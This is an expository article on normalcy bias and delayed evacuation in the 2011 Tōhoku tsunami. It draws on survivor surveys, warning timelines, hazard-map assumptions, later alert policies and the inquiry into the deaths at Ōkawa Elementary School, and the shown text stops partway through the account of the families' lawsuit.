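# Normalcy bias in the 2011 Tōhoku tsunami: delayed evacuation, Ōkawa Elementary School and Kamaishi

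## The earthquake, the tsunami warnings and the meaning of normalcy bias

The magnitude 9.0 Great East Japan Earthquake struck off Tōhoku, the north-eastern part of Japan's main island, on the afternoon of 11 March 2011. About 18,500 people died or went missing, most of them in the tsunami. On much of the coast, people had around half an hour between the shaking and the water, and many delayed leaving. Japanese psychologists and officials often explain this by normalcy bias (*seijōsei baiasu*, or in older usage *seijōka no henken*), the tendency to underestimate a hazard even after a warning, which hampers evacuation. How much of the delay normalcy bias explains depends on what people could have known at each point that afternoon.

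### The afternoon of 11 March

The earthquake began at 14:46, and the strong shaking lasted at least two or three minutes. Ando, Ishida and colleagues (2013) interviewed 150 survivors in six coastal cities in spring 2011 for *Interviewing insights regarding the fatalities inflicted by the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake*, and 97% called it the strongest and longest shaking they had ever felt. At 14:49 the Japan Meteorological Agency, the only body legally allowed to issue tsunami warnings, issued its first. It had calculated a magnitude of 7.9 and forecast waves of 3 m for Iwate and Fukushima prefectures and 6 m for Miyagi, which lies between them.

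The agency had worked for years to get a warning out within three minutes, and it met that goal, but the speed made the warning less accurate. In three minutes the agency could use only the first seismic waves to reach nearby stations, and in this earthquake those waves were too complicated to give a good estimate of its size. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so an earthquake of magnitude 7.9 releases only about a forty-fifth of the energy of one of magnitude 9.0.

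Better data was available within minutes. One of two pressure gauges on the sea floor, 46 and 76 km offshore, recorded a tsunami of 2 m at 14:55 and 5.2 m at 15:00. Under Green's law, a tsunami's height increases in shallower water in proportion to the fourth root of the ratio of the old depth to the new. Here that meant a sixfold increase, to about 12 m and 30 m at the shore, 20 to 25 minutes later. The readings came in live, but the agency treated the gauges as a secondary source and, according to Ando and colleagues, used them only for its third warning.

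The Japan Meteorological Agency raised its tsunami forecast at 15:14 and again at 15:30, the second time to more than 10 m. Few people on the coast received either upgrade, because the earthquake had cut the power and much of the communications network. According to Hashimoto (2013), in the journal *マス・コミュニケーション研究* (Mass Communication Research), the water had already run more than 30 m up the land in places by the time broadcasters aired the third warning. Waves of 10 to 20 m arrived between about 15:20 and 15:35 in most of the towns where Ando and colleagues interviewed people.

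Most people in the tsunami's path survived. *Evacuation*, a World Bank note by Ishiwatari and Arakida, puts the population of the inundated area at about 602,000, of whom 582,000, or close to 97%, escaped. Ando and colleagues give a survival rate of 95 to 97% for the severely affected areas. But these overall rates are a poor guide to the odds of survival where the tsunami destroyed houses. Ando and colleagues also divided the number of dead and missing by the estimated number of people living in houses that collapsed completely. This gave death rates of 4% in Ōfunato, 6% in Ishinomaki, 14% in Kamaishi and 21% in Rikuzentakata.

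In the bay towns, high ground was a 5 to 20 minute walk away. Ando and colleagues conclude from this that most residents, except the elderly and disabled, might have survived if they had left when the shaking stopped. On the plains further south, the water reached 2 to 4 km inland, so leaving early helped less.

### What the coast relied on

People on the Sanriku coast, a stretch of deep bays from Iwate into northern Miyagi, had more experience of tsunamis than people almost anywhere else. The tsunami of 1896 killed about 22,900 people in Tōhoku, and that of 1933 killed about 3,100. In 1960, an earthquake in Chile sent waves across the Pacific that killed 110 more. Residents could draw different lessons from these events. The 1896 earthquake shook the ground far less than the size of its tsunami would suggest. In 1960 there was no local earthquake, and some of the people Ando and colleagues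 interviewed remembered the sea rising slowly, like water filling a swimming pool. About half the population in 2011 was old enough to remember the 1960 tsunami.

Governments and villages had used this experience to prepare for another tsunami. Seawalls lined the shore, and at Kamaishi a large breakwater stood in 60 m of water at the mouth of the bay. Communities had put up about 150 stone monuments. One, in the Aneyoshi district of Miyako, warns against building any house below it. On 11 March, villagers working by the sea ran up the path towards this stone, and the wave stopped 70 m short of it. Towns held evacuation drills on the anniversaries of past tsunamis, but Ishiwatari and Arakida report that attendance was falling every year and that mainly the elderly and children came. Local governments also gave every household a hazard map showing the area that a tsunami from an assumed earthquake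 would flood.

The word "assumed" matters most in that definition. The maps came about in four steps:

1. A government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, took the last 400 years of earthquakes off Tōhoku and divided the fault zone along the Japan Trench into segments.
2. Its committee supposed that each segment breaks more or less independently of its neighbours. This puts a ceiling on the size of any one earthquake. For a segment off Miyagi the ceiling was magnitude 7.5, with a 99% chance of such an earthquake within thirty years. The press made that figure well known.
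3. Iwate and Miyagi prefectures picked three scenarios: an earthquake like that of 1896, one like that of 1933, and a hypothetical one of magnitude 8.0 that combined faults off Miyagi.
4. For every site they kept the worst flooding that any of the three would produce. In Iwate this mostly came from the 1896 scenario and in Miyagi from the hypothetical one.

The procedure was careful in that it used the worst case at each site and even allowed for a compound earthquake. But on 11 March five segments broke together, and the committee's 400-year record contained no comparable event. The likeliest precedent of similar size, the Jōgan earthquake of 869, predated the record.

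In the steep bays, the forecast limit of flooding was close to the real one because the hills stop the water at much the same line, but the forecast depth was too low. Ando and colleagues say in one passage that the forecast heights were a third to a tenth of the real ones, and elsewhere that the real waves were two to five times higher than forecast. By either estimate, second floors that were dry in the scenarios were under water. Few residents knew the maps well, but they did know their designated evacuation sites. Officials had chosen those sites using the same scenarios, so the error also affected people who had never looked at a map.

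### The term in Japanese disaster psychology

According to Quarantelli, who directed the American Disaster Research Center, systematic research on how people behave in disasters began in Japan in the early 1960s, about a decade after it began in the United States. The observation behind normalcy bias was made before the term became popular in Japan. *Human Response to Disasters* (1985) confirmed "earlier findings" that people interpret signs of danger in terms of their daily lives and underestimate the chance of a disaster. Osanai (2014), in *正常化の偏見と防災情報の有効性* (Normalcy bias and the effectiveness of disaster information), traces the Japanese term to around 1990 and to Osamu Hiroi of the University of Tokyo, among others. Hiroi used it to mean people's tendency to think that they will be all right even if a disaster comes, or that they could not possibly be among its victims.

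The psychologist Hirotada Hirose, whose paperback on why people escape too late appeared in 2004, did much to bring the idea of normalcy bias to general readers. In a later essay, *大災害時の避難行動* (Evacuation behaviour in major disasters), he describes a mechanism that keeps the mind steady by treating small abnormalities as normal. He regards it as useful, even economically rational, because a person who prepared for every oddity would end up neurotic. It becomes dangerous when the oddity is the start of something lethal. His main example is the 2003 subway fire in Daegu, South Korea, where photographs show passengers sitting calmly in a carriage filling with smoke, one of them busy with her phone.

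Researchers were applying the term to tsunamis well before 2011. In May 2003 a strong earthquake off Miyagi raised immediate fears of a tsunami, but no significant one came. Toshitaka Katada, a civil engineer at Gunma University who later became well known for his work in Kamaishi's schools, then led a survey of the port city of Kesennuma with Kodama and other colleagues. Their paper, *住民の避難行動にみる津波防災の現状と課題* (Tsunami preparedness as seen in residents' evacuation behaviour), reports that only 1.7% of residents had evacuated with a tsunami in mind. The researchers blamed normalcy bias, but also people's tendency to wait for official information before deciding anything and to expect any tsunami to be just like the last one.

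After 2011 the term spread well beyond psychology. Miyagi Prefecture (宮城県) included it in a school reader, which explains that people ignore unwelcome information and play down what is happening in front of them. *Be aware of gap between recognition and action to improve disaster preparedness*, a 2016 newsletter article from the Japanese Red Cross Society, identifies the bias both in people who heard the alert and assumed the water would not reach them and in those who recalled how little the Chilean tsunami had flooded. Hashimoto applied the term to Sendai, where a survey in September 2011 found that only 8% of residents had thought a catastrophic tsunami possible. He saw a "deep normalcy bias" in households with small children, elderly members or people in need of care, a high share of whom had not expected one. Yet nearly a third of the city's residents who expected no catastrophe had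 not received the tsunami warnings, so it is hard to see how they could have played them down.

### Telling the bias apart from other delays

Used this loosely, the term covers almost anyone who was slow. At least four other causes can produce the same delay.

Some people had no warning. Hirose cites a meteorological agency survey in which about half of the survivors in the three worst-hit prefectures (43% in Fukushima, 53% in Miyagi, 51% in Iwate) knew of the tsunami warning or a call to evacuate before they left. He compares this with a transport ministry survey in which about 63% of people along the affected coast left before the tsunami came, and infers that many acted on their own sense of danger. Missing the warning is therefore less of an excuse for delay than it seems, since even people without a radio could feel the earthquake.

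Others reasoned reasonably from wrong official information. The president of an ironworks in Kamaishi heard the forecast of a 3 m tsunami and sent his employees home, confident that the breakwater would keep the sea out. The government office in charge of the breakwater had stated that it would reduce even a tsunami like that of 1896 to 0.6 m. The wave that reached the area was 10 m high. There were hills directly behind the factory, and the president later said that he would never have let the workers go if he had known the truth about either the wave or the breakwater.

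People who delay evacuation to check on family may be well aware of the danger. A mother may drive towards the shore to fetch her child because she knows the child is at risk. The Sanriku saying *tsunami tendenko*, which means that each person should flee at once and separately, would make little sense if complacency were the only reason people stayed behind. Other people could not move. Ando and colleagues estimated that at least 5% of the population in Iwate and Miyagi were old people who needed long-term care, and a husband, wife or child often stayed with a bedridden relative.

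A delay therefore counts as evidence of normalcy bias only if the person had signs of serious danger and discounted them. Fujimi (2022), in *大切だとわかっているのに災害の備えをしない心のしくみ* (Why we fail to prepare for disasters though we know it matters), defines the term similarly, as knowing that one faces a dangerous situation but making light of it in the belief that it will not amount to much. This definition is narrower than Hirose's, which also includes people who never noticed that anything was seriously wrong.

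Cases in which people had a reason to discount a cue are harder to classify. Osanai, writing about landslides, distinguishes residents who simply feel that such a thing cannot happen from those who argue that the slope held in earlier heavy rain. He calls the second attitude the experience of having had no experience. Tsunami warnings can produce it too. A school reader from Hyōgo Prefecture, *「警報の空振り」を「良かった」と思えるように* (So that we can be glad of a false alarm), reports that 46.7% of residents evacuated after a warning in Hokkaido in November 2006, but only 31.8% did so after another two months later, when people explained that the first tsunami had come to nothing. This cry-wolf effect is a kind of learning, and it may even be reasonable for an ordinary warning, but it is a much weaker excuse after the most violent shaking of one's life. Where it stops being an excuse is a matter of judgement,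 so the test cannot settle every case.

### Yamori's objection

In *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias* (2009), the social psychologist Katsuya Yamori questioned whether the bias exists in the form that his colleagues described. He grants that the concept has helped to identify over-optimistic decisions, but argues that the bias is not strong when people face an alert and develops afterwards, as people try to make sense of what happened. Hatori takes up the point in relation to floods in *住民避難の実態と課題* (Residents' evacuation: realities and problems). Nearly all surveys ask people after a disaster why they did or did not leave, and Hatori questions whether anyone could have told "normal" from "abnormal" at the time. A decision to stay at home seems unremarkable if the alarm proves false, but is treated as a symptom of bias if the water comes.

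This is a serious objection, especially to the most plentiful kind of evidence for 2011, but two studies partly answer it. The 2003 Kesennuma survey followed an earthquake that caused no disaster, so knowledge of a catastrophe cannot have influenced the answers, although the researchers still had to ask for them after the event. Hirose observed people as they decided. He let harmless smoke into a room, and when it entered slowly, the people inside made no move to avoid it. They were slower still in a group than alone. The experiment shows inaction in the face of a plain cue without relying on hindsight, but not what people were thinking. The group effect suggests that some were just waiting for someone else to get up.

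Yamori's argument is weaker against a claim of bias when the cues can be established independently of the outcome. Much of this can be done for 11 March, because seismographs recorded the shaking and the time and content of each warning are known. It is harder to establish whether a given person discounted those cues, because the evidence is mostly survivors' accounts given weeks or months later.

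## What surveys of survivors show about delay and about trust in seawalls and hazard maps

Yamori's objection about hindsight applies least to the survey Katada led in Kesennuma after the 2003 earthquake, which brought no significant tsunami.

### Kesennuma in 2003

Seven weeks after the earthquake, Katada, Kodama and colleagues sent a questionnaire to every household in the districts of Kesennuma that include land at risk from tsunamis, and got back 3,617 of 11,722 forms. Their questions centred on the twelve minutes between the shaking and the announcement that no tsunami damage was likely, when residents had no clear official word on whether a tsunami was coming.

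About 87% of them thought of a tsunami and 64% expected one to arrive, but only 29% thought that they themselves would be in danger. Even in districts wholly inside the hazard zone, fewer than half felt endangered. Katada's team describes two forms of normalcy bias: people may believe that no tsunami will come, or that one will come but not harm them. The Kesennuma figures point mainly to the second, since far more people expected a tsunami than thought they would be in danger.

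Hindsight may still have biased the answers in the opposite direction, since people knew by then that nothing had happened and some may have remembered less fear than they had felt. About seven in ten households also did not reply.

Much of the inaction looks more like waiting than complacency. Among those who had meant to leave but stayed, the most common reason was that they had heard the all-clear, so they had spent the twelve minutes before it waiting. The 1993 tsunami reached Okushiri island in five minutes. About 16% of households sent someone to look at the sea, and in many shoreline districts the share was above 40%. Nearly 90% of respondents believed that the sea draws back before a tsunami, although the 1933 tsunami began with a rise in Kesennuma. People who walked to the shore to check were taking the danger seriously, but they were also exposing themselves to it.

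The researchers also asked what people would have done after an official tsunami warning. Only 40% said they would have left, while another 40% would have waited to see and 20% would have stayed. Many more said they would have left if they had seen their neighbours leaving. Katada's team concludes that most residents failed to decide to leave, rather than deciding to stay.

### What people did first on 11 March

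Surveys of the 2011 disaster are subject to hindsight bias, and also to survivor bias because they exclude the people who died. The best-known government figures come from interviews in July 2011 with 870 people in shelters and temporary housing in Iwate, Miyagi and Fukushima. The results appear in the Cabinet Office's *平成23年東日本大震災における避難行動等に関する面接調査（住民）分析結果* (Analysis of interviews with residents on evacuation in the 2011 disaster).

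| After the shaking stopped | People | Certain a tsunami would reach them | Thought it would not | Swept away or soaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left at once | 496 (57%) | 34% | 41% | 5% |
| Did something else first, then left | 267 (31%) | 20% | 40% | 7% |
| Still doing something else when the water came | 94 (11%) | 11% | 56% | 49% |

The other 13 people were already somewhere safe. People who expected a tsunami were clearly more likely to leave early, but the link is weaker than accounts of normalcy bias suggest. Two in five of those who left at once did not think the water would reach them. They left because of the shaking, because someone called out to them or because others were leaving.

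People who did something else before evacuating mostly went to find or fetch relatives, or returned home. Only 36% had been at home when the earthquake struck. Those still busy when the tsunami arrived more often said that past earthquakes had brought no tsunami, or that they had not thought of one. Normalcy bias is therefore most likely in this group, which made up 11% of the interviewees and probably a larger share of everyone in danger.

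Only 42% of those surveyed had seen or heard the major tsunami warning, the clearest official cue, and about 80% of them felt they needed to evacuate. This suggests that at most about one in five of those who received the warning discounted it, and some of them may have had good reason to think they were on safe ground.

### Reasons for waiting

Ando and colleagues asked more open questions. They interviewed 150 survivors in five Iwate cities and in Ishinomaki for half an hour or longer each, then sorted the transcripts into 25 questions. They warn that the sample is too small to represent the whole coast. In their sample, 47 people (31%) went straight to higher ground, compared with the government's 57%. The two samples differ, but "at once" is also vague, and a person who spent five minutes looking for a coat might or might not be counted. Another 41 people (27%) first checked on family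 or neighbours, 22 (14%) tidied up after the earthquake, and six went to watch the sea.

The 103 people who did not leave immediately could each give at most two reasons. The last column below shows the results of the narrow test for normalcy bias.

| Reason for not leaving at once | People | Evidence of normalcy bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected a small tsunami | 47 (46%) | Possibly, depending on why |
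| Checking on family or neighbours | 40 (39%) | No, since people fully aware of the danger do this too |
| Believed the place was high enough | 19 (18%) | Only if they had no good grounds, such as an official map |
| Thought the tsunami would not reach them | 11 (11%) | As above |
| Did not think of a tsunami | 5 (5%) | Not on the narrow definition, since they discounted nothing |

Between 47 and 77 people gave an answer in the three doubtful rows, with 77 being the total if no one gave two of these answers. So between 46% and 75% of those who delayed gave a reason that might reflect normalcy bias. This is an upper limit on the share who showed the bias, since many of them had some grounds for what they believed.

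Fifty-two interviewees explained why they had expected a small tsunami. They most often cited the 1960 tsunami (27 people, or 52%), followed by earlier warnings (22, or 42%) and nearby breakwaters (17, or 33%). Those who relied on the 1960 tsunami come closest to normalcy bias in the strict sense. That tsunami had come without a local earthquake, so they had to disregard the shaking they had just felt to use it as a guide.

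Only four people named that afternoon's official warning as a reason to expect a small tsunami, which fits poorly with the emphasis Ando's team puts on the low first forecast. However, 42% of the interviewees had received no warning, and 30 people said they would have left immediately if the first forecast had been 10 to 15 m, though that is easy to say in hindsight.

### Perceiving danger and acting on it

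A postal survey in the four most populous coastal cities of Miyagi examined perception more closely. Sugiura, Nouchi and colleagues sent 3,600 forms to randomly chosen voters from affected districts and had 1,412 back by January 2014, as they report in *Survival-oriented personality factors are associated with various types of social support* (2020). Of these respondents, 959 had evacuated.

An earlier analysis of the same survey, from 2019, separated perceived risk (thinking a tsunami likely) from perceived threat (fear, or the expectation of personal harm). Both predicted whether people left immediately and whether they left on their own initiative. Knowledge of local history, science lessons, warnings and drills were also associated with better evacuation, but most of these associations disappeared once the model included perceived risk and threat, which suggests that these factors help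 by changing what people perceive.

Of the 465 people who left on their own initiative, 179 (39%) reported perceiving no risk. That is close to the 41% in the government survey who left at once without expecting the water to reach them. People who scored high on leadership or extraversion were more likely to leave unprompted, whether or not they had perceived a risk.

The team also tested whether normalcy bias is a special case of general optimism. If it were, anxious people should have been quicker to see the danger, but they were not. Calmer people were, if anything, more likely to leave unprompted, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. These results don't support Hirose's idea that the bias is a downside of having a steady mind. But the respondents were recalling their thoughts nearly three years later, and the questionnaire measured personality only roughly, with two items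 per trait.

Other people's behaviour also influenced whether survivors evacuated. Sugiura and colleagues found that 42% of evacuees had received encouragement from someone else and 54% had given it. Schmöcker, Ji and colleagues, in *Evacuation Decisions during the Great East Japan Earthquake*, modelled the choices of 10,384 survivors from a transport ministry survey. In a simple model, the share of people leaving a city influenced an individual about as much as hearing the warning did. This overstates the effect because neighbours share the same coast and loudspeakers. When the researchers tried to correct for that, the estimated influence of others fell by more than half but did not disappear.

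Hearing the warning was the strongest predictor in their main model, followed by personal preparation. They estimate that each minute's delay in the warning meant about 3% fewer people evacuating and surviving. This estimate is rough because they had warning times only by prefecture and the model explains little of the variation between people. It still supports the view that part of the delay in evacuating came from missing information.

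### The people whom no survey could ask

Survivors' answers probably understate how long people delayed, because those who died could not be surveyed. In the government survey, people who ran an errand before leaving seem to have been almost as safe as those who left at once, but this group excludes people whose errands took too long, who either died or appear in the last row of the table.

Surveying only survivors can distort the main figure by a limited amount. If everyone who died had delayed, the share who left at once would fall from 57% to 55% at the death rate estimated for people in Ōfunato whose houses collapsed (4%), or to 45% at the equivalent rate for Rikuzentakata (21%). The findings about people's reasons could be distorted more, and no such calculation can correct them.

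Unlike surveys of survivors, one cohort study includes people who died, because its data were collected before the disaster. Researchers had surveyed residents aged 65 and over in Iwanuma, on the plain south of Sendai, seven months before the earthquake. *Risk of mortality during and after the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake* (Aida, Hikichi and colleagues, 2017) traced the 860 participants who lived in the coastal district. Of these, 33 died on the day of the tsunami, which took 70 minutes to arrive. Distance from the sea mattered most. About 10% of those living within a kilometre of the coast died, compared with 0.5% of those living 2 km or more inland.

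Severe depressive symptoms before the disaster raised the odds of dying almost fourfold, though the estimate is based on only five deaths among 39 people and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 13.5. Aida and colleagues suggest that depression slows people down and leaves them with little hope that fleeing will help, which is nearly the opposite of thinking that all will be well.

Living with a parent also seems to have been dangerous. Four of the 59 participants who lived with a parent died, compared with one of the 68 who lived alone. The difference is not statistically significant, but it fits survivors' accounts of staying for relatives, and this study also includes people who died. Aida's team mentions normalcy bias as a possible cause of delay, but could not test this because the study did not record what participants thought that afternoon or when they left.

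### False alarms

Earlier warnings ranked second among the reasons survivors gave for expecting a small tsunami. The Japan Meteorological Agency had issued 15 tsunami warnings or advisories in the previous four years, and many were followed by little or no tsunami. In February 2010, residents of Iwanuma evacuated after a highest-level alert, but the water never reached land. It also didn't reach land after a lower-level alert two days before the 2011 disaster.

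In *東日本大震災と今後の津波避難対策* (The Great East Japan Earthquake and future tsunami evacuation), the disaster researcher Yoshiaki Kawata cites a transport ministry survey in which 38.6% of residents who knew of the 3 m forecast expected the tsunami to be lower. The forecast was itself far too low. Kawata calls this attitude normalcy bias and attributes it partly to the excessive forecasts of 2010. It is also a clear example of the cry-wolf effect, and the two are hard to separate here.

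In the 2019 analysis of the Miyagi survey, people who had once evacuated unnecessarily were more likely to perceive a risk in 2011, the reverse of a cry-wolf effect. The researchers doubt that an unnecessary evacuation increases people's sense of danger, and think it more likely that people who evacuate once tend to do so again. This need not contradict the falling turnout in Hokkaido in 2006 and 2007, because people who stay home through a false alarm learn that staying was fine, which those who left may not learn. Similarly, in Kesennuma, people who had been through a tsunami without suffering damage were more inclined to think they were safe.

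Hiroaki Yoshii, in *東日本大震災時の津波避難行動* (Tsunami evacuation in the Great East Japan Earthquake), estimates how much time residents would spend evacuating after every alarming earthquake. If a place has one great tsunami a century and an alarming earthquake every five to ten years, residents must flee 10 to 20 times to escape the one tsunami. At about ten minutes each time, that comes to 100 to 200 minutes per century. On these numbers, ignoring strong shaking saves very little time for the risk it carries. The case for evacuating every time is weaker when an official alert keeps people away from home overnight.

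### Seawalls, maps and refuges

The surveys moderately support the idea that walls create a false sense of security. In Kesennuma, residents who found the seawall reassuring were more likely to think they were out of danger. Of the 52 people who told Ando's team why they had expected a small tsunami in 2011, 17 were influenced by breakwaters. The Kamaishi ironworks president who sent his staff home also relied on the breakwater, but his mistaken belief about its engineering came from the engineers.

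These surveys show that some people trusted the seawalls, but not whether that trust led to more deaths than the walls prevented by slowing or reducing the water. None of the surveys compares death rates behind walls of different heights, and any such comparison would have to account for governments building the highest walls where they expect the worst tsunamis.

People also died because they trusted designated evacuation sites. In Takada, the low-lying centre of Rikuzentakata, the city office, the stadium and the high school were all official refuges. The tsunami destroyed 32 shelters. Seventy people fled into one public building there and 11 survived. One of them, a woman in her sixties, had run 50 m from her home right after the shaking and climbed to the third floor. The water pressed her against the ceiling, where she breathed from a small gap of air, and a helicopter rescued her the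 next morning. The people who died around her had evacuated, so it would be wrong to count them as victims of normalcy bias.

Waves of similar height, 12 to 15 m, hit Hirota, another district of the same city. About 1.9% of its population died, compared with 16.3% in Takada. Of the 20 people Ando's team interviewed in Hirota, 80% had run uphill immediately. The sea is visible from everywhere in Hirota, but walls, shops and houses hid it in Takada. Several survivors there said they had not realised how near it was. The hills are also closer in Hirota, so attitudes cannot explain the whole difference in deaths.

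Rikuzentakata was not exceptional. The town of Minamisanriku's *地区・集落避難行動調査結果概要* (Summary of the survey of evacuation in districts and hamlets) is based on interviews that consultants held with local leaders in June 2011. In 62% of 26 outlying hamlets, the tsunami hit at least one of the places where people had first taken refuge, and in 65% some residents had to move again. Of Ando's 150 interviewees, 61 moved to a higher site after reaching their first one. People who kept watching the sea and distrusted the official refuge had another chance to escape.

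Maps continue to influence who leaves. On 30 July 2025, an earthquake off Kamchatka led to tsunami warnings along Japan's Pacific coast, where most people had felt no shaking. Hasegawa and Takabatake (2026), in *Evacuation Behavior in the Absence of Ground Shaking*, surveyed 283 residents of Shingu, a city in western Japan. Only 18% had evacuated. The share was 31% among those who believed they were inside the mapped flood zone and 11% among those who believed they were outside it. Staying because of a map is reasonable if the map is right. The Shingu map assumes a tsunami of about 14 m, and the one that arrived measured about half a metre.

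### Warnings and evacuation orders in 2026

The 2011 disaster may have become a misleading standard for judging other tsunamis, as the 1960 tsunami had been. Keio University's *Measuring the tremors of an earthquake-savvy public* (2016) describes Satoko Oki and Kazuya Nakayachi's comparison of surveys from 2010 and April 2011. People judged smaller tsunamis less dangerous after the disaster than before it. A 3 m wave can destroy a house, but it sounds small compared with a 40 m one.

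Japan has since added an alert that is bound to produce many false alarms. After an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more off Hokkaido or Sanriku, the government can issue an advisory that a larger one may follow. In 2011, a strong earthquake came two days before the great one. The government first issued the advisory in December 2025 and did so again after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake on 20 April 2026.

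Rikuzentakata then surveyed 1,000 residents, of whom 47% replied. Kanno (2026), in *認知度は58％まで向上* (Awareness rises to 58%), reports that 58% had known of the advisory beforehand, about 19 percentage points more than in the December survey. During the week it was in force, 34% checked their emergency supplies, 25% kept themselves ready to flee at once and 31% did nothing special. The head of the city's disaster office expects people to get used to the advisories if nothing follows them, but he does not yet know whether they will make a habit of checking their supplies or of doing nothing.

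Neighbouring Ōfunato has responded to the burden of repeated alarms by ordering fewer people to leave. Until May 2026, even a tsunami advisory, the lowest alert level, triggered an evacuation order for the whole area that the largest expected tsunami would flood, where more than 6,000 people live. Since June, orders under an advisory cover essentially the seaward side of the seawalls, where nobody lives. Under a tsunami warning, the next level up, they also cover places without a seawall, which have about 110 residents. The evacuation area for a major tsunami warning is unchanged.

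The local newspaper *Tōkai Shimpō* gives the city's reasons for the review in *津波注意報・警報に伴う避難指示対象区域見直し* (Review of the areas under evacuation orders). The city said that the new seawalls and automatic gates are complete and working, tide measurement has improved, national guidance has changed, and long evacuations had disrupted daily life. Business owners near the shore objected that the city had given only about ten days' notice and had not consulted them. The newspaper recalled that in 2011 the water reached areas where people had said it never would.

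In the city council debate of 18 June, one councillor accepted that some change was necessary but feared that it would undo years of work on evacuation awareness. Another welcomed the change as good for business, and the mayor said he would use it to attract companies to land inside the flood zone. In response to the first concern, city officials said the basic rule is still that people should head for high ground or get ready to go after strong or long shaking, without waiting for an order. Residents behind the wall would depend on following this rule if the first forecast were again far too low, because the shaking might be their only warning.

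## The deaths at Ōkawa Elementary School: what the inquiry and the courts found

Unlike many of the people in the surveys, the staff at Ōkawa Elementary School in Ishinomaki had heard the major tsunami warning. They had also felt the earthquake and had about 50 minutes before the water came, yet 74 of the school's 108 pupils and 10 of its 13 staff died or went missing.

The city later set up an independent inquiry, the Ōkawa Elementary School Accident Verification Committee (大川小学校事故検証委員会). It found that 76 pupils and 11 staff were still at the school shortly before the tsunami, of whom only four pupils and one teacher survived. All 27 pupils who had left after the earthquake, mostly with relatives who came for them, survived. The other two pupils who died had been absent or had gone home early.

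### The school and the afternoon

The school stood beside the Kitakami River, 3.7 km from the sea. According to the Sendai High Court's 2018 judgment, its grounds were 1 to 1.5 m above sea level and about 200 m from the river embankment. The expected flooding on the city's hazard map stopped about 700 m from the school, which was a designated evacuation site for tsunamis. A hill rose directly behind the school, and landslide works had turned the slope opposite the playground into concrete terraces climbing about 50 m. A road junction that local people called the triangle lay by a bridge about 150 m to the west, 6.7 m above sea level.

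The committee's report, *大川小学校事故検証報告書* (Report on the Ōkawa Elementary School accident, 2014), reconstructs the afternoon as follows.

| Time | Warnings and water | At the school |
|---|---|---|
| 14:46 | Earthquake, about three minutes of shaking | Pupils shelter under desks, then gather in the playground |
| 14:49–14:52 | Major tsunami warning (6 m), then an announcement over the city's loudspeakers | |
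| About 15:00 | | A teacher suggests the hill and hears that it would be difficult; relatives start collecting pupils |
| 15:10–15:15 | A fire engine passes, making announcements | A school bus driver radios that he cannot get a decision from the school |
| 15:14–15:21 | Forecast rises to 10 m, first on television only, then on FM radio | Staff fetch clothes for the pupils; one leaves to carry stoves and firewood |
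| About 15:23 | Two city officials see the tsunami coming over the pine woods on the coast and turn back | Two of their colleagues call at the school and ask about using the gymnasium as a shelter |
| 15:25–15:30 | A city car returns from the coast, making announcements | The same teacher asks about the hill again, gets no answer and goes to check the second floor |
| 15:32 | AM radio reports the 10 m forecast | |
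| 15:33–15:34 | The river is overflowing nearby | Pupils and staff set off for the triangle |
| About 15:37 | The tsunami reaches the school | |

The times are estimates, and the order of some events is uncertain. But the long wait, the repeated warnings and the final destination are well established. The water rose almost to the roof of the two-storey building, so going up to the second floor would not have saved anyone.

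What the adults said to one another is much less certain. The principal was on leave, and the deputy head, who was in charge, died. The only surviving teacher was the head of academic affairs, who had asked about the hill. Of the 232 residents, workers and visitors whom the committee counted in the surrounding district, 181 died. The High Court accepted that the deputy head had also raised the idea of the hill, and that the head of the residents' association had opposed it, saying the water would not come that far. The committee thought it likely that residents took part in the discussion, but could not establish the details. The city's own early inquiry had made this harder, because officials interviewed surviving children in May 2011 without recording the interviews, then threw away their notes.

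There is better evidence on why the pupils did not go home. Ken'ichirō Saitō, in *大川小学校津波訴訟控訴審判決の教育法的分析* (An education-law analysis of the appeal judgment), explains that the staff judged that children would not be safe on the way home or afterwards because of the strength of the earthquake, the tsunami warning and the aftershocks. They therefore kept the children at the school until relatives came.

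### What the committee concluded

The committee's ten members and investigators included psychologists and lawyers. They held 108 interview sessions with a total attendance of 196, including bereaved relatives, survivors, residents and officials. Their task was to find causes and prevent a repetition, not to assign blame, and they assumed that no witness was deliberately lying or withholding information. They included doubtful causes as well as firm ones, and used set phrases to show how certain they were of each.

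They identified two direct causes: the staff took too long to decide to evacuate, and then chose a place close to the river embankment. The grades for the causes behind these decisions vary widely.

| Finding | Committee's grade |
|---|---|
| The hazard map and the school's status as an evacuation site kept staff and residents from seriously expecting a tsunami there | Almost certain |
| Before about 15:15 to 15:20, few people at the school saw an urgent need to leave | Almost certain |
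| Staff rejected the hill early because they doubted that it was safe and did not yet feel much danger | Likely |
| Normalcy bias led staff into optimism without clear grounds | Possible |
| Having rejected the hill once, staff were reluctant to choose it later | Cannot be ruled out |
| The school's weak disaster planning affected decisions on the day | Cannot be ruled out |
| Why staff chose the triangle | Could not be determined |

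The committee raised normalcy bias only as a possibility. It added that trying to calm the children and parents, and seeing residents gathered nearby, may have made the staff more optimistic. The committee's low confidence seems right, because most of the people whose thinking it was trying to explain were dead, and it had to infer the bias largely from the gap between the warnings and the response.

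The committee made a much stronger claim in its preface, where it concluded that the disaster happened because all the causes coincided, and that removing any one of them would have prevented it. The committee's own grades for the causes do not support this. If it could say only that a cause might have contributed, it could not know that removing that cause would have saved the children.

Bereaved families wanted to know why so many children had died at this school alone, and what had happened in their last minutes. They already had reason to distrust official answers. The city limited a briefing in June 2011 to one hour. The mayor spoke there of fate in a natural disaster, and officials said they planned no more meetings. The committee criticised this conduct, but it did not publish which witness had said what, and it could not explain why the triangle was chosen.

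In *大川小学校事故検証に残された課題* (Pending issues concerning the accident investigation at Ōkawa Elementary School), Mamoru Hayashi (2014) cites guidance for lawyers who sit on such inquiries. It warns that an inquiry is likely to stop halfway if the head of the organisation under review does not accept responsibility. In March 2014, within weeks of the report, the families of 23 pupils sued the city and Miyagi Prefecture. One of their lawyers, Kazuhiro Yoshioka, later said that the school would not give out any information and that a lawsuit was the only option left.

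### How the courts' reasoning changed

The families' lawyers claimed negligence both before and after the earthquake. As Yoshioka, Saito and colleagues recount in *What Can We Learn from the Okawa Elementary School Tsunami Litigation?*, the lawyers at first stressed the teachers' actions after the earthquake because they expected to lose if they relied on the school's emergency manual.

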